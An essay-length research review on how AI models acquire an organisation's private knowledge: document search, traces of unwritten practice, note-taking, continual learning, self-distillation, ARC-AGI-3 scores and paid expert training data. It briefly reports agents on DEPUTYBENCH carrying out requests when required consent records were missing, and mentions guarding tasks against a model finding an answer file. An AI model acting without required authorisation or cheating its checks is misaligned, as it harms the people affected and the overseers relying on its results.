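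The biologist could show a general model some examples. Labelling fifty cells would take 25 minutes and cost $25, so the labelling would pay for itself after the model had classified fifty more cells, if it were accurate enough. The biologist could also explain what to look for, although Polanyi would expect the explanation to be incomplete. Slides that the laboratory has already sorted would provide more examples at no extra cost.

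Whether fifty examples are enough depends on what the model has to learn. In the hospital studies above, adjusting a model to another site's images was much easier than matching that site's grading. Examples may therefore help a model adapt to an unusual stain more easily than to a site's grading of borderline cells.

Patel also says that a worker makes a hundred such judgements a day, and that these judgements change from one day to the next. At 25 minutes each, teaching a model a hundred tasks would take about 42 hours, which is worthwhile only for tasks that recur for a year. The argument against separate training runs also depends on the engineer's work costing $5,000. If a coding agent could do the same work for $200, a classifier would break even after 400 cells, and many laboratories could afford their own.

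Makers of custom computer chips once faced a similar problem. They designed each chip themselves and exchanged prototypes with the customer until it worked. Later, as von Hippel describes, they put their manufacturing knowledge into design software and let customers design the circuits. AI developers can divide the work the same way by supplying a general model and an easy method of adding examples, so they never have to learn how each laboratory stains its slides.

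### Finding what is written down

The most direct test of private documents uses historical records donated by a pharmaceutical company. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) recreated the company with its files and access permissions, and two industry experts turned eight real events into tasks. An agent in one of the company's jobs could see hundreds of files, 775 in some cases. The experts also chose a small set of files for each task, usually about nine.

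Three agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given the files experts had selected, and 68.0% when given everything the employee could see. The difference came from search. Agents read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria with the experts' selection, compared with 72.8% when they had to find it themselves. Once they had found the evidence, they passed similar shares of the criteria in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%).

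In this company, then, an experienced employee would have helped partly by knowing where to look. Without that help, and with no previous time in the company, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, still met 79.5% of the criteria. The experts' file selections were also imperfect. On one task the agents did 13 percentage points worse with them, and replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 points. The results apply only to written knowledge, because reviewers had made sure that the files contained enough evidence for every criterion.

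Another way to measure the value of documents is to give the same agent a task with and without them. The results vary a good deal:

- *SkillsBench* (2026) found that written procedures for carrying out a type of task raised success by 16.6 points on average over 87 tasks. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points, depending on the model and software.
- Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect from the guidance files that software projects write for AI agents. Claude Code completed 53.3% of tasks without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex completed 58.8% and 56.9%.
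- *EntSQL* (2026) tested systems that turn business questions into database queries. Supplying the relevant company knowledge often helped greatly, but average accuracy was still only 30.4% in human resources and almost zero in finance.

Documents can help an agent only if they contain something it lacks and can use. Khatri's agents could already read the projects' code, and the near-misses that Khatri examined were mostly engineering mistakes. In one, the agent renewed a login token only after a request had failed, although the task required renewing it in advance. The study had at most 17 tasks and would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. But when one file included a warning that a project's full set of tests took over twenty minutes, Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 23% sooner. In finance, by contrast, the systems had the relevant facts but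 could not write the long queries needed to use them.

A company could also have a model condense its documents into one list of rules. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) describes a system that did this for security policies. It captured 80% of the requirements, and only 0.5% of its claims lacked support in the documents. A missing rule is harder for a user to spot than an invented one, because there is nothing to check. The 80% may be an overestimate, since other models drew up the list of requirements.

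### Unwritten knowledge that leaves traces

Much unwritten knowledge affects what people do, and companies record much of what people do, so their records contain traces of that knowledge. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use such traces in a simulated financial-technology company. One question asked what discount the company owed Dovewood Analytics, a customer, for poor service. Its contract record listed a discount of zero. But on one of 23 recorded calls, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which Dovewood reported an urgent problem, up to fifteen. The support system listed urgent problems in four months, so the correct answer was the maximum of 15%.

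When the rules were written down and agents could run code, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. They did worse when the answer depended on a hidden fact like the salesperson's promise. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in up to 18 of 24 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in up to 13, while the other four models were right in six at most. Claude Sonnet 5 had matched Fable with 25 correct answers on the written rules but got only six right when a fact was hidden. Better general models can therefore recover much more unwritten knowledge from the same company, without experience of working there.

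All the agents together gave only one correct answer in 72 attempts at two of the questions. One of these was which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. Nobody had marked the signed offer, but it was the only one whose price was still valid on the signing date. The strongest agents searched less on these two questions than on any others, apparently because they soon found a plausible record and stopped. An employee who knew how the company filed its offers might have avoided the mistake, but so might a more suspicious newcomer. Gruenbaum and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the simulator, did not test human employees.

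*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that works out the structure of an undocumented database from the queries that staff have run on it. Old queries sometimes contain a firm's private definitions too. *Retrieval and Augmentation of Domain Knowledge for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2025) correctly argues that public data can't reveal these definitions, but it concludes that someone has to ask the firm's experts, which may not always be necessary.

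Traces of experts' work can even be more useful than the experts' own explanations. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, with replies from novice and expert tutors. GPT-4o turned the experts' behaviour into written advice. Novice tutors then received either this advice, a guide based on interviews with experts, or no advice. Without advice, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. With the interview-based guide, they scored 0.43 points below, and with GPT-4o's advice they scored about the same as the experts'.

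GPT-4o also graded the replies, which were clearly better than those from the interview-based guide in how caring they seemed, but not in how useful they were. Still, a model evidently could find something in the experts' work that they had left out of their interviews. A firm that records its experts' decisions may need fewer interviews.

### Noticing what is missing

If the knowledge has left no trace, the system has to ask someone. Researchers have built simulated workplaces for this, including TheAgentCompany, which *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes as a small software firm where language models play the agent's colleagues. They are a limited substitute for real colleagues, who may not realise that they know something useful or may be too busy to explain it. Hayek also wrote that others can use a person's local knowledge only with that person's active cooperation, and staff who expect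 an AI system to replace them have little reason to cooperate.

A more basic difficulty is that a model has to realise it needs to ask. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents would carry out a request only when company records permitted it. Strong models did very well when the records were complete, but sometimes went ahead when researchers removed decisive records. In one task, the files contained consent from four people but no record for two others whose consent was also required. A careful person with no experience of the company would have stopped, so this looks like a weakness in general judgement, similar to the failure to ask for missing facts in law.

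### Learning by trying

Trial and error is slower than search but can uncover rules that reading misses. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied software projects with unwritten conventions. In one project, the code added a standard phrase to every search query. Stored documents needed the same phrase for searches to work well, but this was not written down anywhere in the project. An agent wrote code that omitted the phrase, which ran without an error but made the search results worse.

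Giving the agent summaries of what it could learn by reading the relevant code raised its success by only about one percentage point. Jiang and colleagues then let it practise:

1. They removed the body of a working function and asked the agent to rewrite it.
2. They ran the original and the new version on the same inputs and showed the agent where the results differed.
3. The agent revised its version up to three times and recorded what it had learned.
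4. When the agent later opened related code for a new task, the software showed it the relevant lessons automatically.

The success rate was 19.1% for the ordinary agent and 32.1% for the agent that learned by practising. A version that took its lessons from reading the code instead reached 27.5%. Practice therefore accounted for roughly a third of the improvement, and most of the rest came from better storage and delivery of written lessons.

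The practice was safe because it took place on a copy of the project, where existing code provided the correct answers. The original developers also knew the conventions, or once had. Testing an agent on facts that nobody knows is much harder, because whoever writes the test needs to know the answers. For those facts, the best evidence still comes from real use, as when airlines learned how long their engines could run between overhauls. A model can help design better trials and analyse the results faster, but it can't speed up the engine wear that those trials need to measure.

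### Engineers placed with customers

AI companies also send their own engineers to work with customers, as OpenAI did with John Deere. This fits von Hippel's prediction that problem-solving moves to where the hard-to-transfer information is. But it is weak evidence that models need local experience, because the engineers may be spending their time on tasks such as obtaining passwords and connecting old software, which take time however much the model knows.

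Penda's clinics provide a more detailed record of this kind of work, although Penda's own staff did much of the work. The staff already knew which tests the clinics offered and when clinicians wrote their notes, so a better model could have got this information from them before the launch. Nobody knew how the software would perform with many users at once, but engineers could have simulated that without patients.

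An AI company could learn much more from its placements by recording how many hours its engineers spend on each type of problem. If better models reduce the hours spent discovering local rules but not the hours spent connecting software, general training is replacing experience, even though the engineers still have to visit.

### Does each organisation have to be learned separately?

Narayanan and Kapoor are partly right that each organisation may need its own feedback loop, because each often has its own facts to learn. Working with other customers would not reveal what a salesperson promised Dovewood Analytics. But methods of finding such facts carry over. Jiang and colleagues used their practice method unchanged on six scientific software projects, where it raised the share of bugs fixed from 27.2% to 31.2%. Each project needed its own practice, but this took computing time rather than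 years of employment.

Von Hippel takes an older example from the economist Zvi Griliches. Plant breeders developed hybrid corn separately for different places because soil, rainfall and pests varied, but they did not have to reinvent hybrid breeding each time.

The more similar organisations are, the less separate learning each one requires. Suppose the first deployment in an industry takes 1,000 hours of learning, and 70% of what the developer learns applies to every firm. Each later firm then takes 300 hours, so a hundred firms take 30,700 hours, compared with 100,000 if nothing carried over. If only 20% applies to every firm, the total is 80,200. None of the studies above measures how much knowledge firms share. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) points out that the necessary knowledge varies between departments and teams as well as between companies,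 so even a second deployment in the same firm may require new learning.

General advice can also do harm where local practice differs. A study cited in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) gave agents general written procedures in real software projects. The gains were limited, and some results got worse because the advice conflicted with the project. A developer who brings lessons from one customer to the next therefore needs to check which still apply.

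Privacy limits this sharing more than it limits learning within one organisation. Besides firms' own reluctance, Narayanan and Kapoor mention regulations that may restrict sharing in areas such as healthcare. A hospital that can't release patients' notes for training may still be able to use a model on those notes under its own controls, but the developer can't use them to improve the model for others.

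Organisations can share some lessons without sharing the records behind them. Penda found that the tool should check notes before the clinician explains the plan to the patient, and that lesson contains no patient's details. Companies can also disguise records, as Hua and Lian did when they rewrote the pharmaceutical company's files so that none matched a real product or person. Unusual cases are the hardest to disguise, because the details that make them informative may also identify the patient or customer. Organisations can therefore pool what they know about common problems most easily, but each may have to learn about many of its rare and serious problems from its own records.

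## Learning on the job after release

New employees also start without an organisation's private knowledge, and most become useful within a few months. A model that learned as quickly could start with general training and gain domain experience at work, so pretraining would not have to replace that experience.

### Workers who adapt to the workplace

New technology often spreads slowly because people have to rebuild their workplaces around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because owners had to rearrange the machines. In the passage that Patel quotes, Byrnes observes that experienced, entrepreneurial immigrants avoid this delay and join an economy at once, and argues that artificial general intelligence will be able to do whatever they do. A surgeon who arrives from abroad, for example, learns how the hospital works and adapts to it, so nobody has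 to redesign the hospital.

A foreign surgeon usually cannot start "at once", because they need a licence and some supervision. Even the experienced temporary doctors in Norway had to study each practice before starting. Because the surgeon has already spent years operating elsewhere, the comparison is good evidence that experienced workers adjust quickly to a new site, but not that anyone can do the work without experience of it.

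Byrnes expects that one of today's language models would fail badly if asked to found a company and run it for years. Patel agrees that current models can't adapt to a job as the surgeon does, and adds that an AI worker with this ability would be easier to hire than a person. An employer could start another copy of a model that has already done the job well, instead of risking a bad choice by hiring a stranger.

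Patel's evidence that models could not learn on the job in December 2025 was that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude too low. This is weak evidence, because revenue would also be low if cautious firms were slow to adopt capable models, which is the explanation Patel wants to rule out. How models store and use what they encounter at work is better evidence.

### Three places to keep a lesson

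| Where the lesson goes | What the system stores | Experience needed | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | A detailed internal record of the session | One document or a few examples | Everything, once the session ends |
| Notes and memory files | Sentences that the model chose to write | One event, if the model recognises that it matters | Whatever the model left out or could not put into words |
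| Weights | Small changes to billions of numbers | Usually a very large number of examples | Details of single cases, and sometimes older abilities |

The context window is the material that a model can use at one time. As the model reads, it computes a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and keeps them so that it can refer back. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel works out how much storage this takes for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Each token in context adds about 320 kilobytes. In training, the model read 15 trillion tokens, and each weight takes up 16 bits, so the storage available per token was

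70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits

The model therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage for a token in context as for a token in training. This helps explain why it can use a fact after seeing it once in a session, whereas training usually takes many repetitions. But the ratio doesn't measure how much the model understands, because training text is highly repetitive and the weights need to store only what helps predict more of it.

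The same figures show why a company can't just leave one session open for a year. At 320 kilobytes per token, the session's record becomes as large as the model itself after roughly 430,000 tokens. Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so an eight-hour shift on video would need about 2.6 terabytes. Text is much more compact, and newer designs compress the record, but long contexts can also make a model less accurate. Amodei told Patel that this may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then let customers use longer ones.

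Notes take up far less space. At the end of a task, the model writes down information that later sessions will need, such as which customer database the finance team trusts. Software loads the short notes into every later session, and the model opens longer files only when it needs them. A model that reserves 400,000 tokens of its context window for notes and adds 2,000 a day would fill that space in 200 days. It could then condense old notes or move them into files.

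Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. In his example, a student tries a saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to another student who has never played. None of the students will learn to play well, however many continue the chain. Polanyi would agree, and the argument is convincing for skills that the model lacks. But a model starting work in an office is often more like a trained saxophonist joining a new band, who mainly needs to know which songs the band plays and in what key.

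It is still hard for a model to know what to write down. It has to separate what it learned this week from what every copy already knows, then guess what will matter later. The engineers who designed the circuit-board machines often misjudged what would matter, even though they had some of the relevant facts.

### Changing the weights

Training on new material can overwrite what a network has already learned. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers limit the forgetting by mixing old data with the new, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA works for modest changes but not for large new skills.

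Google researchers have also tried changing the model's design. Titans has a small memory module that updates its own weights when it encounters something surprising, while the main model stays fixed. HOPE has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. It beat standard models on several benchmarks, but the largest version had only 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers did not test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just made the model forget a little less.

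Getting enough data is another problem. Cursor Tab, a programming tool that suggests edits, learns continually from more than 400 million requests a day. It uses all of them to learn one thing, which suggestions programmers accept. Patel notes that no model has yet learned different things for different users in this way, because one user's sessions don't provide enough data. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a model to learn how a particular firm works.

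The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that if a model keeps changing after release, safety tests from before the changes might no longer be valid.

### A model that teaches itself

On-policy self-distillation is an attempt to put lessons into the weights using much less data. Ordinary distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one. In self-distillation, the stronger model is the same model with more information, such as everything it read during a week at a company. Ronak Malde, who founded a company called Trajectory to sell this kind of learning, explained the method in a talk published as AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026):

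1. The model attempts a task without the extra information. This copy is the student.
2. A second copy with the same weights, the teacher, receives the extra information and then reads the student's attempt.
3. At each point in the attempt, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

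If the teacher gives word *w* a probability of *q(w)* and the student gives it *p(w)*, training reduces

loss = −Σ *q(w)* · ln *p(w)*

Suppose the student is writing a query and must name one of two databases. It gives the old database a probability of 70% and the one the finance team trusts 30%. The teacher, which has read the team's messages, gives the old database 5% and the trusted one 95%. The loss is 1.16, and it falls to its minimum of 0.20 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student will then usually choose the trusted database without having seen the messages.

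Self-distillation extracts more from one attempt than reinforcement learning usually does. Malde compares an ordinary end-of-task reward to an essay marked 87 out of 100 with no comments. Self-distillation gives feedback on every word, and it does not require an automatic score or a replica of the workplace. The student model also doesn't have to memorise a transcript of the whole week, because training changes only the predictions that the extra information affects.

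Long tasks can make training unstable. In Trajectory's experiments, this happened with models of around 120 billion weights on tasks that involved using software tools 50 to 100 times. When the student strayed from the route the teacher would have taken, the teacher kept correcting it, and the student came to produce hesitant words like "but" and "wait" more and more often.

The teacher can also have too much information. If it knows that a customer can't log in because a security token has expired, the student may learn to assume this instead of checking. Trajectory used another model to replace such answers with advice to search the logs, and gave less weight to stretches where the student had gone off course. Malde reports that a 120-billion-weight model then did better than it did with reinforcement learning on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks from the company Mercor, but the published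 account doesn't include scores.

Trajectory still collects experience, trains in batches and then uploads the new model. Malde says a complete system for continual learning is a long way off.

Self-distillation also depends on the model learning the right lesson during the session. If it drew a wrong conclusion about the company, the teacher will have it too, and training will build it into the weights. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might give a week's work a thumbs up or down, and the model would then absorb what it learned in the approved sessions. This would filter out obvious failures, but it could miss errors such as a bad contract clause, which can look fine for months.

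Patel also proposes, more speculatively, that a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. A program called EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of play on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice, partly because it simulated dozens of games for each real step. A model could probably reproduce a company's software well enough to practise on, but the company's customers would be much harder to simulate.

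### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of video games, also called ARC-AGI-3, that test whether a model can learn something unfamiliar within a session. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games avoid words and familiar symbols, and the foundation scores models on private games that are deliberately unlike the public examples.

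Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The scoring rewards efficient learning as well as success. For each completed level, apart from a cap for unusually fast play,

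score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure comes from a fairly strong player among those who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score, so a model that completed just that level with twice the human number of actions would score about 1.7% for the game. The best frontier model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.5%, which suggests that it rarely got past the introductory level.

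Part of the later improvement came from letting models retain more information during a session. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% when the official software discarded its reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of keeping the reasoning and summarising older material in long sessions, without changing the model.

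ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long sessions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in compact symbolic form and invented its own shorthand to track them.

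The adapted setup in which GPT-6 Astra averaged 99.9% preserves the model's own reasoning rather than giving it a strategy. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* nevertheless credits the score to the harness, meaning the software around the model. The foundation had also tested giving a model a strategy, using software that researchers designed around three of the public games. With that software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. GPT-6 Astra's results in the adapted setup are much more even, since an average of 99.9% leaves almost no room for failure on any game.

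The standard scores may also be closer to human performance than they look. If GPT-6 Astra had completed every level with the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could get the same score by playing some games extremely well and failing others.

Practice on similar games could also explain the result. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles like those in a test, and suggests that something like this happened with the foundation's earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' colour numbering without being told it. If OpenAI trained on many invented games, the result would still show transfer to new ones, but it would be weaker evidence of a general ability to learn unfamiliar things.

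In March, the foundation argued that models' ability to reason was still tied to their knowledge of a domain. Near-perfect results on unfamiliar games six months later are strong evidence against the broadest version of that claim.

### From games to workplaces

These games change only when the player acts, the result appears immediately, and mistakes harm nobody. The score counts actions but not the reasoning between them, so a model isn't penalized for thinking longer before a move. A person can solve most of the games in a few minutes. At work, colleagues and customers keep acting while the model thinks, and it may take a year to find out whether a decision was good.

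The results are therefore most informative about tasks like learning an unfamiliar computer program, which also responds at once and which an engineer can reset. They are less informative about tasks like Penda's, where staff had to watch real consultations to find out that the warnings came too late. Patel's examples of skills that are hard to practise in a data centre include winning court cases and building a business. A developer can't run a thousand copies of the same trial to see which argument works, so a model has to learn a lot from each attempt.

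A more informative test would give an agent a hundred tasks from one organisation, in order, and compare it with a copy that starts every task with no memory of earlier ones. The difference in their performance would measure learning on the job, and it should grow as the series continues.

The closest experiments from 2026 are narrower. The agents in *PRAXIS* got better at software projects with unwritten conventions by practising on them. The robot model π0.7 learned to use an air fryer from spoken coaching, and its predecessor π∗0.6 had already learned from its own attempts. But engineers organised the practice in each case, so the results don't show whether an agent would keep improving on its own over months of varied work.

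### Would better memory be enough?

Some researchers think that developers can get most of the benefits of continual learning without a new way to update a model's weights. If an employee takes six months to become fully useful, a context window that held six months of work could give a model the same experience. Patel sets out this argument before disputing it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he argues that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

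Developers can also train models to take better notes. One copy finishes a task and writes notes, and fresh copies use them on other tasks, some similar and some quite different. The reward depends on how well those copies do, with a small penalty for the length of the notes. This teaches the model what is worth recording and when to ignore the notes. A firm can keep the notes when it switches to a new model, which may be able to condense them further.

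Patel's main objection is that people compress what they see instead of storing it all, and that compression helps them apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that only accumulates records would miss this benefit, and the records would become very expensive to keep. The objection is weaker against a model that keeps good notes, because those are already compressed. But the model may still fail to apply a written lesson to a case that looks different from the one that prompted it.

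The best method depends largely on what the model has to learn. A one-sentence note can record the finance team's choice of database. If thousands of customers need the same skill, such as making sense of badly organised spreadsheets, the developer can add it to the next model's training. Notes are least suitable for a skill that is specific to one site and hard to describe, such as recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides. The model may then need labelled examples in context or a small weight update.

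On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower when it had to rely on its notes than when its reasoning was preserved. Note-taking was therefore still a substantial weakness in September 2026, even in games that are mostly short.

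## What purchased expert data shows about pretraining

A developer can pay experts to turn their work into practice material for a model instead of waiting for the model to learn on the job. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to do this, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). It is not obvious why anyone would pay so much if broad training carried over easily to new kinds of work.

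### From an expert's task to a change in the weights

According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026), software engineers build simulated workplaces, such as a copy of Slack or Salesforce. Agencies such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake recruit doctors, lawyers and bankers, who invent tasks, write the expected solutions and set the grading rules.

Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, mention a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, on which bankers look up financial data. One task for it might go through these steps:

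1. A finance professional asks for the five-year compound annual growth rate of several companies and writes down the correct figures. For a company whose revenue grew from $200 million to $322 million, the answer is (322 ÷ 200)^(1/5) − 1, or 10%.
2. A second expert tries the task without seeing the answers, to make sure that it is possible. The builders also look for ways to cheat, such as a file of answers that the model could find.
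3. The model attempts the task 64 times, and a program gives each attempt a score of 1 or 0. Suppose two attempts succeed, so the average score is 0.03.
4. In a simple version of the training method, the size of each adjustment to the weights depends on the attempt's score minus the average. The two successes get +0.97 and the 62 failures get −0.03. The model becomes much more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.
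5. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one.

If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time. Developers can also train a model directly on good demonstrations, which is easier to set up. One founder said companies behind the leaders tend to prefer this method.

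### What the companies spend

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain. At $400 an hour, $2,000 covers only five hours of an attorney's time. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for one product, ChatGPT Agent. In China, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a record of the steps someone took in an app sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $150 to $450), and a full recording of a piece of office work sells for about 10,000 yuan.

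The firmest figure for the size of the trade comes from Mercor's financial documents, which The Information saw in July 2026. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, so they spent roughly $560 million in six months through a single agency. Other figures are less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms.

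Developers spend far more on computing than on expert data. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Mercor's revenue from all its customers over six months was about 6% of that. But this comparison understates the importance of purchased tasks, because some of the computing is used to train models on them. Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

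### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that spending on expert data shows that AI companies expect their models to keep generalising poorly, since people don't need a special training phase for every program they might one day use. He reasoned that rehearsing each skill in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that human-level AI is not near if they won't.

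Patel draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a post in which the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) compares the trade in expert data to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write specialists' reasoning directly into code. Specialists now supply worked examples, and developers train models to copy them. Millidge became slightly less optimistic about how soon human-level AI would arrive, reasoning that a system with the core ability to learn wouldn't need so much help.

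Millidge also compares two open models. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge credits the gap almost entirely to training on more data that is closer to the skills people test. Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence for this, but proposes a good experiment, training an old design and a new one on both old and new data with the same amount of computing. This would show how much the data matter, but not how much of the benefit came from paid experts, because models generate much of the newer data.

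The comparison with expert systems holds better for cost than for results. An expert system could use only what its specialists could put into words. A model can learn things from examples that nobody has stated, as face recognition showed, and pretraining often lets it handle cases that none of the examples cover.

The first half of Patel's dilemma depends heavily on what "soon" means. Patel suggests that human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years. A company that expected it in three would still have products to sell in the meantime. If spreadsheet tasks bought for $10 million brought in an extra $1 million a month, they would pay for themselves within a year. The spending is therefore decent evidence that the companies don't expect models to learn every job unaided within months, but weak evidence of what they expect by 2030.

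Some people who expect rapid progress told Patel that buying expert data is only a step towards an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel replied that such a researcher would not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint. He is right, but a developer could buy PowerPoint tasks to earn revenue and research tasks to make progress.

### Other reasons to buy practice

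An alternative explanation is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every customer teach it. If 10,000 firms each spent 20 hours, at $50 an hour, teaching a model to use the same accounting program, the total would be $10 million, about 33 times the price of a $300,000 simulated copy of the program. If this explanation is right, developers should buy practice with tools that many customers share and very little that is specific to one firm. They mostly do. Excel, Salesforce, Slack and popular websites come up repeatedly. But a developer whose model couldn't learn on the job would also start with these products, because they have the most users.

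A more informative test is to give a model an unfamiliar tool that nobody has paid to train it on. GPT-5.4's success in rare programming languages suggests that strong models can use such tools when the software responds immediately.

Alternatively, the variety of practice may matter more than any single skill. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a later essay by Patel, describes this as the companies' main research bet. The companies hope that training a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach it to keep working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. If they are right, models should improve in domains for which nobody bought data, and each new domain should require fewer purchased tasks than the last.

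Developers may also be paying for reliability, because a pretrained model can know how to do a job and still do it properly only now and then. Reinforcement learning needs some initial success of this kind. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, while one that succeeds on 0.01% has only about a 1% chance even in 128. Purchased tasks therefore work best when pretraining has already made the model able to solve them sometimes. Millidge likewise thinks that reinforcement learning began to work because language models had become good enough to earn some reward unaided. If developers are mainly buying reliability, models should already succeed occasionally at most purchased tasks, and training should make them succeed regularly.

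A test run by Mercor suggests that inconsistency is only part of the problem. Its APEX-Agents benchmark has 480 tasks for corporate lawyers, investment banking analysts and management consultants. According to *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed 45.0% of them on a single attempt in June. It solved 246 tasks, or 51%, at least once in four attempts. If more practice only made the model dependable on those 246, its score would rise by about six points and it would still fail nearly half the tasks. However, the model could easily fail all four attempts at a task it solves once in 64, and a model that knows the law can still make the same careless mistake every time.

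### Whether practice in one domain helps in another

In early work on reinforcement learning, DeepMind hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would apply what it had learned to other games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn the next. Its Go program was far better than any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes this history and suggests that language models may have a milder form of the same problem.

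The essay compares how much information models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Late in pretraining, each token (a word or part of a word) gives the model about three bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit, and only after 10,000 or more tokens of reasoning, which is about 30,000 times less information per token. The essay proposes that reinforcement learning therefore makes models very good at what they practise and adds little elsewhere. It acknowledges that the argument is weakened by differences in the value of information, since learning that a method worked is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

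The Atari programs had no pretraining, so OpenAI's o1 is a better guide to what happens when a model starts with broad knowledge. Barber and Denain say that OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems. McCoy and colleagues then tested it on tasks that nobody would buy practice problems for, such as decoding letter ciphers. It did much better on the ciphers than GPT-4, which did not have this training. This suggests that training transfers between similar tasks, since a cipher is fairly close to a mathematical puzzle, but the two models also differed in other ways.

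Harvey's legal training allows a cleaner comparison because the company tested the same model before and after. The gains shrank as the tests became less like the training, from nine percentage points on similar legal tasks to almost nothing on general professional reasoning. Better software may explain part of the larger gain. But training in one profession is a poor test of the companies' bet on variety. In Physical Intelligence's experiments, variety did help robots with unfamiliar tasks.

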